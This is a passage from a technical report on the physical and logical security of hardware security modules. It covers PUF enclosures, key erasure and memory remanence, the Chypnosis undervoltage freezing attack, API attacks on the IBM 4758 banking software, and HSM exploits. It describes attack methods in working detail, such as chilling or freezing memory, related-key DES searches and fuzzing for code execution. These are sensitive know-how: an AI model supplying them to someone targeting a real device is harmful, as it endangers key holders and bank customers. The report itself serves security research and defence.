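The device could instead set the key bit to 1 if an odd number of cells read 1, and to 0 otherwise. An attacker who destroys any one cell then has only a 50% chance of guessing the bit. But if even one cell drifts, the device gets the wrong key and the owner loses everything on the device.

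The covers face the same trade-off. In temperature tests from −20°C to 60°C, usually no more than three to five values were wrong. A code that corrects five errors would be enough for that, but could not repair the 23 values that an unrepaired hole spoils. The same code could, however, fill in ten values if their positions were known, and the repaired 0.3-millimetre hole left only eight missing. An attacker with clean readings of the other 120 values could therefore recover those eight without guessing. Immler and colleagues expect attackers to work at the temperature at which the factory first measured the cover, so that the code's full capacity is available to correct the damage they cause.

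The allowance for temperature may also have to be larger. Immler and colleagues tested three covers and reported that a representative group of values drifted by less than 130 points after compensation. Using data from the same project, Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues found in *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) that at 60°C most values had shifted by up to 700 points and some by as much as 1,500. Shifts of that size cross one or more 500-point intervals.

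### The attacker as an eavesdropper

Garb and colleagues looked for a code that corrects drift without helping the attacker, and based it on the wiretap channel, a problem in communication theory that Aaron Wyner studied in 1975. In this problem, a sender's message reaches the intended receiver over one noisy line and an eavesdropper over a noisier one. Wyner proved that a sender who accepts a shorter message can encode it so that the receiver reads it almost without error while the eavesdropper learns almost nothing.

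In the enclosure, the factory measurement corresponds to the sender. The receiver is the same device at a later startup, when its readings contain noise and drift. The eavesdropper is someone who has drilled through the enclosure and reads what remains, so the damage affects their readings in addition to the noise.

Garb and colleagues designed a code with 128 positions. They simulated both channels to find out which positions the device and the attacker could each read. Positions that even the intact device reads badly hold a fixed symbol. Positions that both can read hold random symbols, which carry no information but confuse the attacker. The rest hold the secret. With eight intervals, or three bits per value, the device could read 102 positions, which make up a 306-bit secret, and the attacker could read 22 of them. In simulation, the device failed to recover its secret about four times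 in a million at 20°C. Garb and colleagues calculated that an attacker would still have to guess 100 bits. Their design works from 5°C to 35°C, a much narrower range than in the earlier tests.

Maringer and Hiller (2025), in *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection*, showed that the figure of 100 bits cannot be right unless the stored correction data gives away part of the secret. They asked how long a key any code could protect, and considered an attacker who drills one hole and taps the wire between the measuring circuit and the key generator. That wire carries the same digital values that the device itself uses. The attacker can read them once, before the device notices the damage, and lacks only the values that the hole has destroyed. Those values are the only source of secrecy, which leads to a simple limit:

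secret key bits per value ≤ *I* × *p*

Here *I* is the information, in bits, that a new reading gives about the factory value, and *p* is the share of values that the hole destroys. With eight intervals, *I* is just under 3. A hole slightly wider than 300 micrometres destroys 23 of the 128 values, so *p* is 0.18. The limit is then about 0.54 bits per value, or 69 bits for the whole enclosure. Maringer and Hiller also proved that suitable codes approach this limit as the number of values grows.

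A real enclosure has a limited number of values and needs some of them as a margin against chance variation. Maringer and Hiller calculated how many values are needed for 128-bit security, a common target in cryptography, if the device may fail to recover its key once in a million starts.

| Share destroyed | Intervals | Impossible with fewer than | Enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 4 | 606 values | 1,399 values |
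| 18% | 8 | 459 values | 1,508 values |
| 10% | 4 | 1,117 values | 2,664 values |
| 10% | 8 | 850 values | 3,178 values |

The prototypes have 128. An attacker who does less damage forces the designer to use a larger PUF, because fewer values stay hidden.

Maringer and Hiller think that manufacturers could reach the required numbers by making the electrodes smaller. Doubling the electrodes to 32 on each layer would not be enough by itself. It would give 512 values, but a hole that cut one electrode on each layer would destroy only 47 of them, or 9%, and even an enclosure that lost 10% would need at least 850 values. Narrower tracks would help, because the same hole would cut more of them.

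Maringer and Hiller also considered an attacker with perfect instruments who taps the electrodes directly and can measure any number of times. This attacker can learn a value more precisely than the device can, which is a particular problem when the intervals are narrow. With four or eight equally likely intervals the attacker gains little, but with 32 or more the theorems no longer guarantee any secret key. The calculation assumes that tapping so many wires destroys twice as much of the enclosure, or 36% of the values. They call this assumption reasonable but do not derive it.

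These results are theorems about a model whose measured inputs include the spread of the values (2,241 points), the noise (129 points) and the 18% loss from a hole. The model treats the values as independent, although Immler and colleagues had found that an attacker who knows a value's neighbours can guess it somewhat more easily. It leaves out temperature and places damage at random, whereas a real hole damages a row and a column. The numbers in the table also omit a small remainder term in the formulas.

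Of these inputs, the loss from a hole is the most doubtful, because it assumes that the attacker makes no repairs. The repaired 0.3-millimetre hole changed only eight values, or 6%. At three bits each, the same reasoning leaves at most 24 bits to guess, whatever code the designer chooses. This kind of proof can use a guaranteed minimum of damage to calculate the least an attacker must guess, but experiments with drills and copper wire still have to establish that minimum. Immler and colleagues could not test an obvious better repair, patching the hole with a matching piece cut from another cover, because they lacked a laser that could cut the material.

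### Limits of a key without a battery

While the device is off, nothing monitors the enclosure, so an attacker can drill, repair and try again for as long as they like. The device checks the enclosure only when it next starts. Premise 1 therefore changes for such an enclosure. Every useful intrusion must leave damage that the attacker cannot undo, but it need not be detected as it happens.

While the device is on, the key is held in registers, small stores inside the processor, and an attacker who reads them does not need the PUF. Measuring the enclosure again would be a slow way to detect an intruder. Petrie and Aarne note that generating a key from a PUF might take seconds, while active sensing can respond in closer to milliseconds. They suggest either combining the PUF with active sensing or arranging the enclosure so that nobody can reach the registers and signal wires without first destroying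 the PUF. The prototypes combine the PUF with active sensing, so a running device still has to detect the intruder and erase its secrets in time, as premise 2 requires.

Although each enclosure produces a different key, a manufacturer normally installs the same firmware on every device of a model. If the enclosure's key encrypts only the firmware, an attacker who obtains one decrypted copy can load it onto other devices after tearing off their enclosures, if their processors accept firmware from outside. Using the enclosure's key to encrypt a private signing key unique to each device avoids this problem, because a signing key leaked from one device can't be used to sign for the others.

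## Erasing keys in time, and what can remain in memory

Once a sensor detects an intruder, the device must destroy its keys before the intruder can read them. Premise 2 also requires that nothing readable remains. The 4758 erases its keys by cutting the power to the memory that holds them.

### Why the 4758 does not overwrite its keys

The secrets occupy 8.5 kilobytes of static random-access memory (SRAM). An SRAM cell stores one bit in a pair of circuits that keep each other in their present state. The cell needs only enough current to replace the charge that leaks away, so a small battery can preserve the contents while the card is unplugged.

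Erasing a memory by writing zeros over it takes energy and a circuit that can step through the addresses, but an intruder may already have cut the power or stopped the processor. Smith and colleagues found it very difficult to guarantee enough energy for overwriting in every kind of attack. Cutting the power and shorting the supply pin to ground instead needs only a switch and drains all the cells at once.

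An attacker could try to keep the memory powered through its other pins, because a voltage on a data or address line can leak into the chip. The 4758 therefore shorts the supply and, at the same moment, puts all these lines into a state in which they carry almost no current. It then erases its ordinary working memory and holds the rest of the card in reset.

*SRAM Has No Chill* describes Volt Boot, an attack that recovers a memory's contents without cooling the chip. Modern chips often power their memory and processor separately, so an attacker can keep the memory powered from outside while the processor restarts, then read the data it still holds. Designers therefore have to consider every route by which power can reach a memory.

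The 4769, a descendant of the 4758, keeps its most valuable secrets in a separate memory chip built for fast erasure. IBM says clearing the chip takes less than a millisecond.

The 4758 also contains a megabyte of flash memory, which it does not erase. Flash stores data as trapped electric charge and keeps it without power, so shorting the supply would not erase it. Anderson and Markus Kuhn point out in *Tamper Resistance – a Cautionary Note* that removing the charge from EEPROM, a similar memory, takes a relatively high voltage. An attacker who can withhold that voltage can prevent the data from being erased.

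IBM stored the card's software in flash because the battery-backed memory was too small for it. Smith and Austel (1998) explain in *Trusting Trusted Hardware* that the software did not need to be erased because it did not need to be secret. It still had to be protected from alteration, so the flash is inside the secure boundary, where anyone who tries to reach it should first trigger the tamper response.

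When a card has both erasable and permanent memory, secrets can be copied from the first into the second. Smith and Austel give the example of a malicious command that makes the card treat the secret memory as new software and copy it into flash. The tamper circuit would later wipe the original but leave the copy. A bug in the operating system could also let a hostile program send the secrets off the card before any tampering began. Erasure therefore protects the secrets only if the card's software has prevented them from being copied elsewhere.

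### The race between the circuit and the intruder

Suppose an intruder's first disturbance of a sensor starts a stopwatch. Three times then matter:

- *t*<sub>d</sub> is the time the device takes to raise the alarm.
- *t*<sub>e</sub> is the further time until nobody can read the memory.
- *t*<sub>a</sub> is the time the attacker needs, from the same starting point, to freeze the memory, disconnect it from the erasing circuit or read it.

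The keys are safe if

*t*<sub>d</sub> + *t*<sub>e</sub> < *t*<sub>a</sub>

The erasure time includes the time the cells take to lose their charge after the switch closes. *t*<sub>a</sub> excludes preparation that disturbs no sensor, so an attacker will do as much work as possible before disturbing one. The numbers in this table are invented to illustrate the condition.

| Attack | Detection | Erasure | Attacker needs | Outcome |
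|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drill a hole and attach a probe | 1 ms | 20 ms | 5,000 ms | keys erased |
| Drill a hole and spray in coolant | 1 ms | 20 ms | 200 ms | keys erased |
| Chill the memory unnoticed, then drill and probe | 1 ms | 60,000 ms | 5,000 ms | attacker reads the keys |
| Cut off the erasing circuit with explosives | 1 ms | 20 ms | 0.002 ms | erasure never starts |

In the first case, the device finishes in 21 milliseconds, about 240 times faster than the attacker, so better drilling would hardly help. In the third case, the attacker drills no faster and the mesh detects the drill just as quickly, but the attacker wins by making the memory retain its data longer.

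The fourth case is more realistic than it may seem. *Physical Security Attacks & Defenses* (Weingart, 1999) lists shaped charges, explosives that drive a narrow jet of metal through a target, as one way to get into a device. A jet moving at five kilometres a second crosses a centimetre in two microseconds. But the attack would work only if the memory survived the blast and the attacker reconnected its power before the data faded.

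### How long memory keeps its data

Data fades at very different rates in different chips. Engineers realised in the 1980s that cold SRAM could keep its contents for seconds or minutes without power. In the chips of that time, the effect began at about −20°C, so designers made some devices erase their keys whenever they got colder than that.

In *Low temperature data remanence in static RAM*, Skorobogatov (2002) tested whether this rule still held. He filled eight types of chip with all ones or all zeros, removed the power for a set time, restored it and counted the bits that had kept their values. He repeated this at different temperatures, with the supply pin shorted to ground and with it left unconnected. These are the results for five of the chips at room temperature.

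| Chip and year of manufacture | Current when idle | Retention, pin shorted | Retention, pin unconnected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toshiba TC5564, 1989 | 1 nA | 3,519 ms | 13,100 ms |
| Dallas DS2064, 1999 | 2 nA | 2,316 ms | 12,200 ms |
| Samsung K6T0808, 2000 | 9 nA | 1,366 ms | 4,611 ms |
| NEC D4364C, low-power version, 1987 | 319 nA | 65 ms | 206 ms |
| NEC D4364C, standard version, 1987 | 1,697 nA | 12 ms | 37 ms |

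Shorting the pin cut the retention time by a factor of two to five across the eight chips, which supports IBM's choice of circuit. But the Toshiba chip still kept its data for three and a half seconds at room temperature with its supply shorted. If that figure is used in the first row of the earlier table, the device's margin over a five-second attack shrinks to about a second and a half.

Several chips kept data for dangerously long at temperatures above −20°C, where the old rule would not trigger an alarm. Skorobogatov concludes that some chips need cooling to at least −50°C to keep 80% of their data for a minute, while others do so at room temperature. The room-temperature claim is hard to reconcile with his own list, in which the longest time at room temperature is 13 seconds. His poster *Hardware Security* gives retention times of up to 10 hours, depending on the temperature.

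The cause is leakage. When the power goes, the charge that represents a bit drains away through transistors that are switched off but not perfectly closed. Hoque, Halseide and colleagues, in *Data Remanence Vulnerabilities in Commercial SRAM at Low Temperature*, describe the retention time as roughly

*t* ≈ *C* × Δ*V* / *I*

where *C* is the capacitance of the point that stores the charge, Δ*V* is the voltage it can lose before the bit becomes unreadable, and *I* is the leakage current. With invented values of 2 femtofarads, half a volt and 0.05 picoamperes, the bit lasts 20 milliseconds. Halve the leakage and it lasts 40. Leakage falls exponentially as a transistor cools, so moderate cooling can lengthen retention a great deal.

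Hoque and colleagues measured how long data remains in the memory of an ordinary microcontroller, a small processor used in household devices, after the power is cut. They stored a black-and-white picture in the memory and switched the power off and on. At room temperature, the picture began to break up after about 14 milliseconds without power and was gone after 45. At −25°C, it was still almost intact after 600 milliseconds. Retention time therefore doubled for roughly every 9°C of cooling.

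They also compared three separate memory chips and found that the one with the smallest transistors lost its data soonest, because it leaked most. Skorobogatov had found the reverse in a pair of Hyundai chips, where the later one, with smaller transistors, kept its data longer, so newer hardware can't be assumed to lose data sooner. Low leakage saves battery power, and manufacturers advertise it, but the chips that best suit a battery-backed device for that reason also lose their data most slowly.

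Skorobogatov suspects that manufacturers do not control retention time, since it varied even between versions of the same chip. A device maker who changes supplier, or whose supplier changes its process, could therefore end up with chips that retain keys for too long, even if the design stays the same. He recommends testing samples before use and measuring the idle current of every chip in a batch, since this measurement is quick and gives a fair indication of retention time.

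### How much of a key has to disappear

A partly decayed key may still be useful to an attacker. Skorobogatov calculates that an attacker who recovers a 128-bit key with 13 wrong bits, without knowing which ones are wrong, has about 2 × 10^17 combinations to try. Ten thousand computers, each testing a billion keys a second, would need six hours. With 25 wrong bits, the number of combinations rises to 2.5 × 10^26, and the same computers would need about 800,000 years. He therefore advises leaving the memory without power until at least 20% of the cells have lost their data.

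That margin is too small against an attacker who studies the chip afterwards. Hoque and colleagues explain that slight differences between the two halves of a cell give most cells a preferred value, which they take whenever they power up with no data left. An attacker can learn these values by switching the chip on and off a few times. Any cell that reads the opposite of its preferred value cannot have decayed, so the attacker knows that bit of the key is correct.

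In a random 128-bit key, about 64 bits will differ from the preferred values of their cells. If 25 of those have decayed, the other 39 still differ, so the attacker knows they are correct and only has to find the 25 wrong bits among the remaining 89. The same ten thousand computers would take about 27 years to search the roughly 8 × 10^21 combinations, and ten times as many would take under three years. Cells also lose their data at different times, from 12 to more than 30 milliseconds in the microcontroller, and an attacker who has measured the order could start with the cells that decay first.

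The second half of premise 2 is therefore probabilistic. A designer has to keep the memory unpowered until almost every cell has decayed, which happens later than the point at which the contents look like noise.

### Traces that outlast the power

Storing a value for a long time can leave a trace that remains after the charge has gone, an effect called imprinting, whereas cold only delays the loss of data. A cell that holds the same bit for years wears unevenly because the same transistors are switched on the whole time. This shifts the balance between the cell's two halves, which changes the value it tends to take when it starts up. Weingart's list of attacks includes imprinting by temperature, voltage and radiation, so an attacker may be able to speed up the effect.

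Even if the circuit detects the intrusion at once and drains every cell in a millisecond, the attacker can still read the imprint at leisure, so the device has to prevent imprinting during all the years before the attack. One way is to invert the stored bits at regular intervals, so that each cell spends as much time holding a one as a zero. Smith and Weingart mention that the 4758's software takes imprinting into account, but they don't give the method.

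Replacing the keys also helps. A 4758 can generate a new key pair, sign the new public key with the old private key and then delete the old private key. An attacker who recovers the old private key from an imprint cannot use it to decrypt messages encrypted with the new key, but might use it to sign a false replacement key. Smith and Weingart suggest giving certificates an expiry date to strengthen the scheme.

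Gutmann (2001), in *Data Remanence in Semiconductor Devices*, warns that the currents inside a working chip can also alter transistors outside its memory cells. Circuits that handle the same key every day could wear in a pattern that depends on the key, and no erasing circuit is connected to them.

### Chypnosis

In 2025 a group at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, Ruhr University Bochum and the University of Adelaide found a way, without cooling or ageing a chip, to stop it from erasing its data. Mitard, Monfared and colleagues (2026), in *Chypnosis*, lower the supply voltage until the transistors can no longer drive one another. All activity stops, including the clock, the regular pulse that paces the circuits. But memory cells need less voltage to hold a bit than logic needs to change one. Between those two voltages, the chip stays frozen with its data intact for as long as the attacker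 maintains the voltage.

A chip with a voltage sensor should detect the drop and erase its secrets. The sensors raised the alarm when the researchers lowered the voltage slowly, but a drop thousands of times faster froze the chip before the sensor finished measuring or the response started.

The researchers tested field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the customer configures after manufacture, from AMD and Microchip. They also loaded one of the AMD chips with OpenTitan Earl Grey, an open-source security chip design whose alert handler receives alarms and triggers countermeasures.

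| Protection | Chip | Result of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Two published clock sensors that overwrite secrets when the clock stops | AMD Kintex-7 | alarm raised, overwriting failed |
| Built-in voltage sensor | AMD Kintex-7 | no alarm |
| Built-in anti-tamper module, set to erase at once | Microchip PolarFire SoC | no alarm and no erasure, most reliably at low clock speeds |
| OpenTitan alert handler, set to its fastest response | AMD Kintex-7 | key registers not cleared |

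The clock sensors are the most instructive failure. They detected the attack quickly, so they met premise 1. They then tried to erase the secrets by loading random numbers into the registers that held them. But a register accepts a new value only on a clock pulse, and the attack had stopped the pulses, so the erasure could not happen.

Mitard and colleagues then read data from a frozen chip. They could tell whether a register held a one or a zero by aiming a laser at the back of the silicon. In a second method, they sent radio-frequency signals into the chip's power supply and measured the reflections, which depend slightly on the stored bits. This recovered one byte of an encryption key, although the circuit had split the key into three random-looking shares to defeat such measurements. The researchers had first taken 20,000 measurements with known data to learn how each bit affected the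 signal. They did not extract a whole key, but since the frozen state lasts indefinitely, they expect an attacker could repeat the process for the other bytes.

The researchers notified the manufacturers in June 2025. Microchip's *PSIRT-118* (2025) confirms that the PolarFire SoC is affected and says the company is studying its other products. Microchip considers it extremely unlikely that anyone could steal the keys that protect the chip's configuration during programming, because the chip derives them in several stages and customers usually program it infrequently and in a trusted place.

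AMD's bulletin *Undervoltage-based Static Side-channel Attacks (“Chypnosis”) on FPGAs* lists two affected families, Kintex-7 and Artix-7, and a dozen more under investigation. AMD says the attack can work on any chip that lacks an effective way to clear its data when the voltage drops. It also says a well-designed application keeps keys in registers only briefly, so an attacker would have to freeze the chip at the right moment. But a device that constantly signs or decrypts gives the attacker many such moments.

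Mitard and colleagues proposed connecting the alarm directly to a reset input that many registers have. This input forces a register to a fixed value without waiting for the clock, and they found that it still works at the low voltage. Both companies recommend this fix.

A plain reset to zero would leak how many ones the key contained, because every register holding a one would draw a little current as it changed. The design therefore stores each secret bit in two registers, one holding the bit and the other its opposite. The alarm forces one register to zero and the other to one. Depending on a random choice made earlier, either both registers change or neither does, so the current no longer reveals the bit.

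The improved design withstood the attack on chips from both manufacturers. On a small encryption circuit, it raised power consumption from 116 to 143 milliwatts and lowered the maximum clock speed from 197 to 151 megahertz. AMD believes the fix can work but has not independently confirmed it.

The reset and IBM's short circuit both work because they need no clock or processor, but the sensor must still trigger them in time. Mitard and colleagues had direct access to the chip's power supply, which an attacker could not reach on a 4758 without getting through the mesh, and they did not test a module of that kind. They also did not test chips with permanently fixed circuits. Such chips generally have less internal capacitance than FPGAs and may be less vulnerable, although the sensors they defeated on the FPGAs were themselves fixed circuits.

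### Keeping the memory erasable

Smith and colleagues describe it as a complex task to keep the 4758's memory in a state that allowed fast and complete erasure. The memory had to stay in that state throughout the card's life, even when the card was not running or was unplugged. The sensors and circuits that ensure this are called environmental failure protection. The certification rules also allow exhaustive testing under extreme conditions instead, but IBM considered this impractical for a device with more than one complex component.

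The 4769's temperature threshold of −38°C has a tolerance of three degrees, so a particular module may not react until −41°C. The sensor also takes time to cool. If an attacker chilled the module by ten degrees a second and the sensor lagged half a second behind the memory (both figures are invented), the memory would reach −46°C before the alarm. The 4769 therefore also treats an abnormally fast change of temperature as an attack. Its designers still need a memory that erases reliably at temperatures well below −38°C. No practical threshold would be warm enough for the slowest of Skorobogatov's chips, so designers would have to choose a different chip.

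The battery needs a voltage threshold for a similar reason. As it runs down, its voltage could fall into the range that Chypnosis exploits, where the memory keeps its data but the circuits guarding it no longer work. The 4769's limit of 2.4 volts, for a nominally 3-volt battery, works only if the erasing circuit still functions at that voltage and reacts faster than the voltage can fall.

The thresholds also determine how easily an honest owner loses the keys by accident. A module will erase itself if it spends years in a warehouse and nobody changes its battery. With the older threshold of −20°C, it would also erase itself if a carrier left it outdoors on an ordinary cold night in much of Canada. A warmer threshold makes it harder for an attacker to slow the erasure, but also makes it more likely that a delayed delivery will erase the keys.

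Smith and Weingart wanted a way to revive cards that had lost their keys by accident, but saw that any such procedure could also return to service a card that someone had opened and modified. IBM's later module, the 4769, avoids this risk by not allowing revival, since it can't complete its start-up sequence without its secrets.

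## Stealing keys without opening the enclosure

A device's tamper sensors can't detect someone who only sends it commands. Premise 3 therefore requires that an intact device never reveals or misuses its keys through its ordinary interface. IBM allowed for this kind of failure in its security policy for the 4758 Model 2. It reasoned that if someone signs with a private key that the card has certified, either the signer is the named application on an untampered card, or that application "gave away its key".

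### Commands that are safe one at a time

Programs use an HSM through an application programming interface (API), a fixed set of commands for tasks such as encrypting data or signing a message. *API-Level Attacks on Embedded Systems* (Bond and Anderson, 2001) describes attacks in which someone sends valid commands in an unexpected order and gets a result that breaks the designer's security policy.

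A simple example uses two commands that most HSMs offer. One, called wrapping, encrypts a key under another key and returns the ciphertext, so that owners can move keys between devices. The other decrypts ordinary data. Suppose an attacker wants to learn key A and has permission to use key B. They ask the device to wrap A under B, then to decrypt the resulting ciphertext with B as if it were ordinary data. The device returns A in readable form, although both commands worked correctly. *Everybody be Cool, This is a Robbery!* (2019), by the security team at the cryptocurrency company Ledger, lists this attack among the design weaknesses of PKCS #11, a standard API for HSMs.

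The usual remedy is to give every key a type that limits which commands can use it. If B can be used to wrap keys but not to decrypt data, the attack fails. IBM's banking software for the 4758 used key types, but two Cambridge researchers found a way to extract its keys.

### The attack on the 4758's banking software

IBM supplied the Common Cryptographic Architecture (CCA) software free with the card, and banks used it to protect their cash machine networks. A CCA data key encrypts ordinary data. A PIN derivation key is used to calculate a customer's PIN from the account number. An exporter key encrypts other keys so that they can leave the card, but it cannot encrypt data of the user's choosing. Anyone who knows the value of a suitable exporter key can therefore read every key the card can export.

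Mike Bond described the CCA's weaknesses in 2001 (*Attacks on Cryptoprocessor Transaction Sets*). He and Richard Clayton then built a working attack and ran it on a real card in a simulated bank (*Experience Using a Low-Cost FPGA Design to Crack DES Keys*). The attack exploited the way bank staff enter keys, the length of the keys, and the way the CCA joins two short keys into a long one.

Two banks have no higher key with which to encrypt the highest-level key they share, so they split it into parts, and a different security officer types each part into the card. The card combines the parts with XOR, which compares two strings of bits and writes a 1 wherever they differ. For example, the parts 1011 and 0110 give the key 1101. The officer who holds 0110 cannot work out the key from that part. But if that officer types 0111 instead, the key becomes 1100, and the officer knows that it differs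 from the intended key only in the last bit. One person can use this to create thousands of keys and know how they differ from one another without knowing their values.

The CCA's keys were for DES, a cipher from the 1970s. A DES key has 56 bits, so there are 2^56, or about 7.2 × 10^16, possible keys. Clayton and Bond's search machine tested 33 million keys a second and would have needed 69 years to try them all. However, they did not need to find any particular key. They had the card create 16,384 related keys and encrypt the same block of zeros under each one. The machine encrypted zeros under one guess after another, and compared each result with all 16,384 at once. The chance that a guess matches one of them is

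2^14 / 2^56 = 2^−42

On average this takes 2^42 guesses, or about 37 hours, and half of all searches finish within 25.4 hours. The attacker knows the differences between the keys, so finding one reveals all the others.

Banks protected their most valuable keys with triple DES, which uses two DES keys as the halves of a longer one. It encrypts with the first half, decrypts with the second, and encrypts with the first again. There are 2^112 possible keys, far too many to search. But if the two halves are identical, two of the three steps cancel out and leave ordinary DES. The CCA allowed these "replicate" keys so that the card could work with older equipment. Its specification did not allow a full triple-DES key to leave the card encrypted under a replicate key, because that would protect a strong key with a weak one. However, the CCA did not bind the halves of a key together, so an attacker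 could find two replicate keys, each with only an ordinary DES search, and combine one half of each into a full exporter key.

The attack needed two searches because an exporter key can't encrypt a block of zeros. The first search found a data key that the exporter keys could encrypt instead, and the second used that data key to find the exporter keys. In Bond's original version, the attacker had to finish each search before continuing, and so had to visit the card three times, a week to a month apart. An attacker who knew the differences between the related keys didn't have to wait, because he could use any one of them immediately and calculate its value later. Otherwise, the card would have had to prepare a second set of results for each of the 16,384 possible data keys, which would have taken ten days at 300 commands a second.

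Clayton and Bond ran the search on a $995 FPGA evaluation board, which was about 20 times as fast as an 800-megahertz PC. They carried out the full attack twice in 2001. The searches took a total of about 27 hours in one run and 32 in the other, compared with an expected 51.

*Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758*, a University of Cambridge website, reports that the attacker needed about 20 minutes alone with the device and one person's permission to combine key parts. According to the site's FAQ, the attacker also needed permission to export keys, encrypt data and generate replicate keys. The Cambridge researchers estimated that perhaps three or four people in a bank would have the necessary access, though another insider might steal one of their passwords. With a PIN derivation key, the thief could calculate the PINs of thousands of customers. The bank would probably not notice until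 customers complained about withdrawals they had not made.

IBM warned its customers in November 2001 and released a new version, CCA 2.41, in February 2002. The new version separated the job of changing a key from the job of checking and completing it. It also stopped users from turning replicate keys into full ones during import, and from exporting a full key under a replicate key. Banks that wanted the upgrade for other reasons could switch these fixes off.

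Clayton and Bond's attack worked around the specification's rule against exporting a full key under a replicate key. While studying the attack, IBM found that its code had never enforced that rule.

### What the Level 4 certificate covered

The attack did not contradict the 4758's Level 4 certificate, because the certificate did not cover the CCA. IBM divides the card's software into four layers and specifies in its policy for the Model 2 which layers it submitted for validation with the hardware.

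| Layer | Software | Part of the validated module |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Permanent self-test and start-up code | yes |
| 1 | Updatable self-test and start-up code | yes |
| 2 | Operating system | no |
| 3 | Application, such as the CCA | no |

The start-up code, which IBM calls Miniboot, controls which software can be loaded onto the card and certifies the keys the card uses to identify itself. IBM wanted the platform to be secure whatever customers loaded into the upper layers, and expected application developers to have their own software evaluated. It wrote this policy in 2000, when Level 4 was still a goal for the Model 2. The original model's 1998 certificate likewise covered what IBM calls the foundational hardware and software.

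The University of Cambridge website says that the CCA had not been validated at all, and questions the value to a bank of a certificate that can leave out the API the bank uses. Attestation would not have revealed the problem either, because during the attack a card could have signed a true statement that nobody had opened it and that it was running IBM's genuine software.

### Searching for bad sequences automatically

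Bond found his attacks by studying the manual. A computer can do much of this work if someone rewrites each command as a logical rule for what an attacker can obtain from what they already have. In the wrapping example, one rule is that an attacker who can use A and B can obtain A encrypted under B. Another is that an attacker who can use B and has anything encrypted under B can obtain the contents. A theorem prover combines such rules until it derives the secret key or runs out of new conclusions. If it derives the key, the derivation is a list of commands that carries out the attack.

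Paul Youn, Ben Adida, Mike Bond and colleagues applied this method to banking APIs in *Robbing the Bank with a Theorem Prover* (2005). Their program rediscovered the known attacks that relied purely on sequences of commands. Matteo Bortolozzo and colleagues extended the method to real devices in *Attacking and Fixing PKCS#11 Security Tokens* (2010). Their tool, Tookan, tested which commands a device accepted, searched a model of that device for an attack, and then tried the attack on the device itself. Tookan found working attacks on nine of the 17 commercial devices they tested.

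If the search ends without finding an attack, it can prove that no sequence of the modelled commands reveals a key. But these models usually treat encryption as unbreakable, so they would miss an attack that depends on searching for a 56-bit key unless someone added a rule for it. A model based on the manual would also have missed IBM's coding error, because according to the manual, the card refused the command.

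### Taking control of an HSM through memory errors

The CCA attack needed an insider with permission to use the card, but in 2019 Ledger's researchers took over an HSM without any password. The manufacturer, Gemalto, identified the device as the SafeNet ProtectServer PSI-E2/PSE2, according to CERT-EU's *A Hardware Security Module is found not immune to hacking* (2019), a memo from the EU institutions' cybersecurity team. The device held a FIPS 140-2 Level 3 certificate.

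At the Black Hat security conference, Bedrune and Campana (2019) described a card with epoxy-coated components that plugs into a server. They assumed the attacker controlled the server and could send messages to the card but did not know its passwords. A dishonest data centre employee or a remote hacker who had broken into the server might be in that position.

The weakness was in how the card's software read those messages. A program sets aside memory for each piece of incoming data. If the program doesn't check messages properly, a malformed one can overwrite neighbouring memory or make the program treat one kind of data as another. A carefully designed message can then make the processor run the attacker's instructions.

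The researchers found such errors by fuzzing, which means altering valid messages at random and watching for crashes. They used a feature that lets customers install their own modules to see what happened inside the card, but an attacker would not need this feature to exploit the flaws. The PKCS #11 interface has only about 70 functions, but the card supported about 250 cryptographic operations through them, so there was a lot to test. Ledger reports 14 vulnerabilities, one of which let an attacker without a password run code on the card.

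The card also ran a version of Linux from 2009, gave every process full privileges, and did not check its software at startup. The researchers disabled the password check and extracted every protected key. The card stored its keys encrypted in flash memory, but code running on the card could access the one key that decrypted them all.

They also changed the random number generator so that an attacker could predict any key the card created later. They used a separate error in the check on software updates to install a backdoor that would survive a full update. The vendor fixed the vulnerabilities. Such a backdoor would be especially serious in a restricted chip, because the chip could keep signing attestations after the attacker had taken control of the software that checks for compliance.

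Independent researchers rarely examine HSMs, which are expensive and usually sit in secured rooms. Bedrune and Campana cite prices from $9,500 to $29,500 for three models. As with Level 4 enclosures, there may be few published attacks partly because few people have tried.

### Disclosures in 2025 and 2026

Entrust's nShield Connect is a network appliance with an HSM card inside it. Entrust says in *Understanding the nShield Connect Appliance Security Advisory, published August 28, 2025* (2025) that penetration testers gained access to the appliance through a USB port on its front panel, but not to the card or its keys. The attack requires physical access, and Entrust has released an update that blocks it.

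The public vulnerability records list related flaws in three nShield products. Someone who removes the tamper label and screws without damaging them can get inside the appliance without leaving evidence (*CVE-2025-59703*). An attacker with physical access and elevated privileges can falsify the record of tampering (*CVE-2025-59702*). The board that manages the chassis accepts altered software from anyone with full control of the operating system (MITRE's *CVE-2025-59695* (2025)). An attacker who reaches that board directly can make lasting changes to its software and influence how the appliance starts (Tenable's *CVE-2025-59694*).

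If Entrust is right, premise 3 held for the card, and the failures were in the appliance around it. But a buyer who relied on the appliance's label or tamper log would have had no reason to suspect an intrusion.

An HSM can also fail by creating a bad key. In October 2026, the certificate company eMudhra said a fault had produced guessable private keys for eight of its root certificates, which browsers use to decide which websites to trust. Each key contained one byte of randomness instead of 48, so an attacker would need to try at most 256 values. According to OpenNET's *Проблемные корневые сертификаты eMudhra были сгенерированы в HSM и прошли независимый аудит* (2026), eMudhra had generated the keys at a formal ceremony in HSMs certified to FIPS 140-2 Level 3. The fault occurred while the HSM was wrapping and unwrapping keys, and independent auditors did not notice it. The cause is still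 unknown. Because the private keys never left the HSM in readable form, nobody could see that most of their digits were zeros.

Some attacks need only the device's signatures. An RSA signature is the solution to an equation that is easy to solve with the private key and very hard to solve without it. In 2007, Joux, Naccache and Thomé showed that an attacker who obtains solutions for enough numbers of a certain form can calculate others with less work than finding the private key by known methods. A device that signs whatever it receives would supply those solutions, and the attacker could then forge a new signature.

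Researchers carried out the forgery in 2026 for 1,024-bit RSA, using 1,380 years of processor time over five months. Schneier (2026) points out in *New Attack Against RSA* that the attack works only on signatures without padding, the standard formatting that most systems add to a message before signing. An HSM can therefore prevent it by refusing to sign unpadded numbers.

A mathematical weakness in the cryptography would let an attacker succeed without touching the device. The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* (2026) reports that the two companies found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, which prompted a warning from the US National Security Agency in December. The flaws do not affect NIST's newer standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers.

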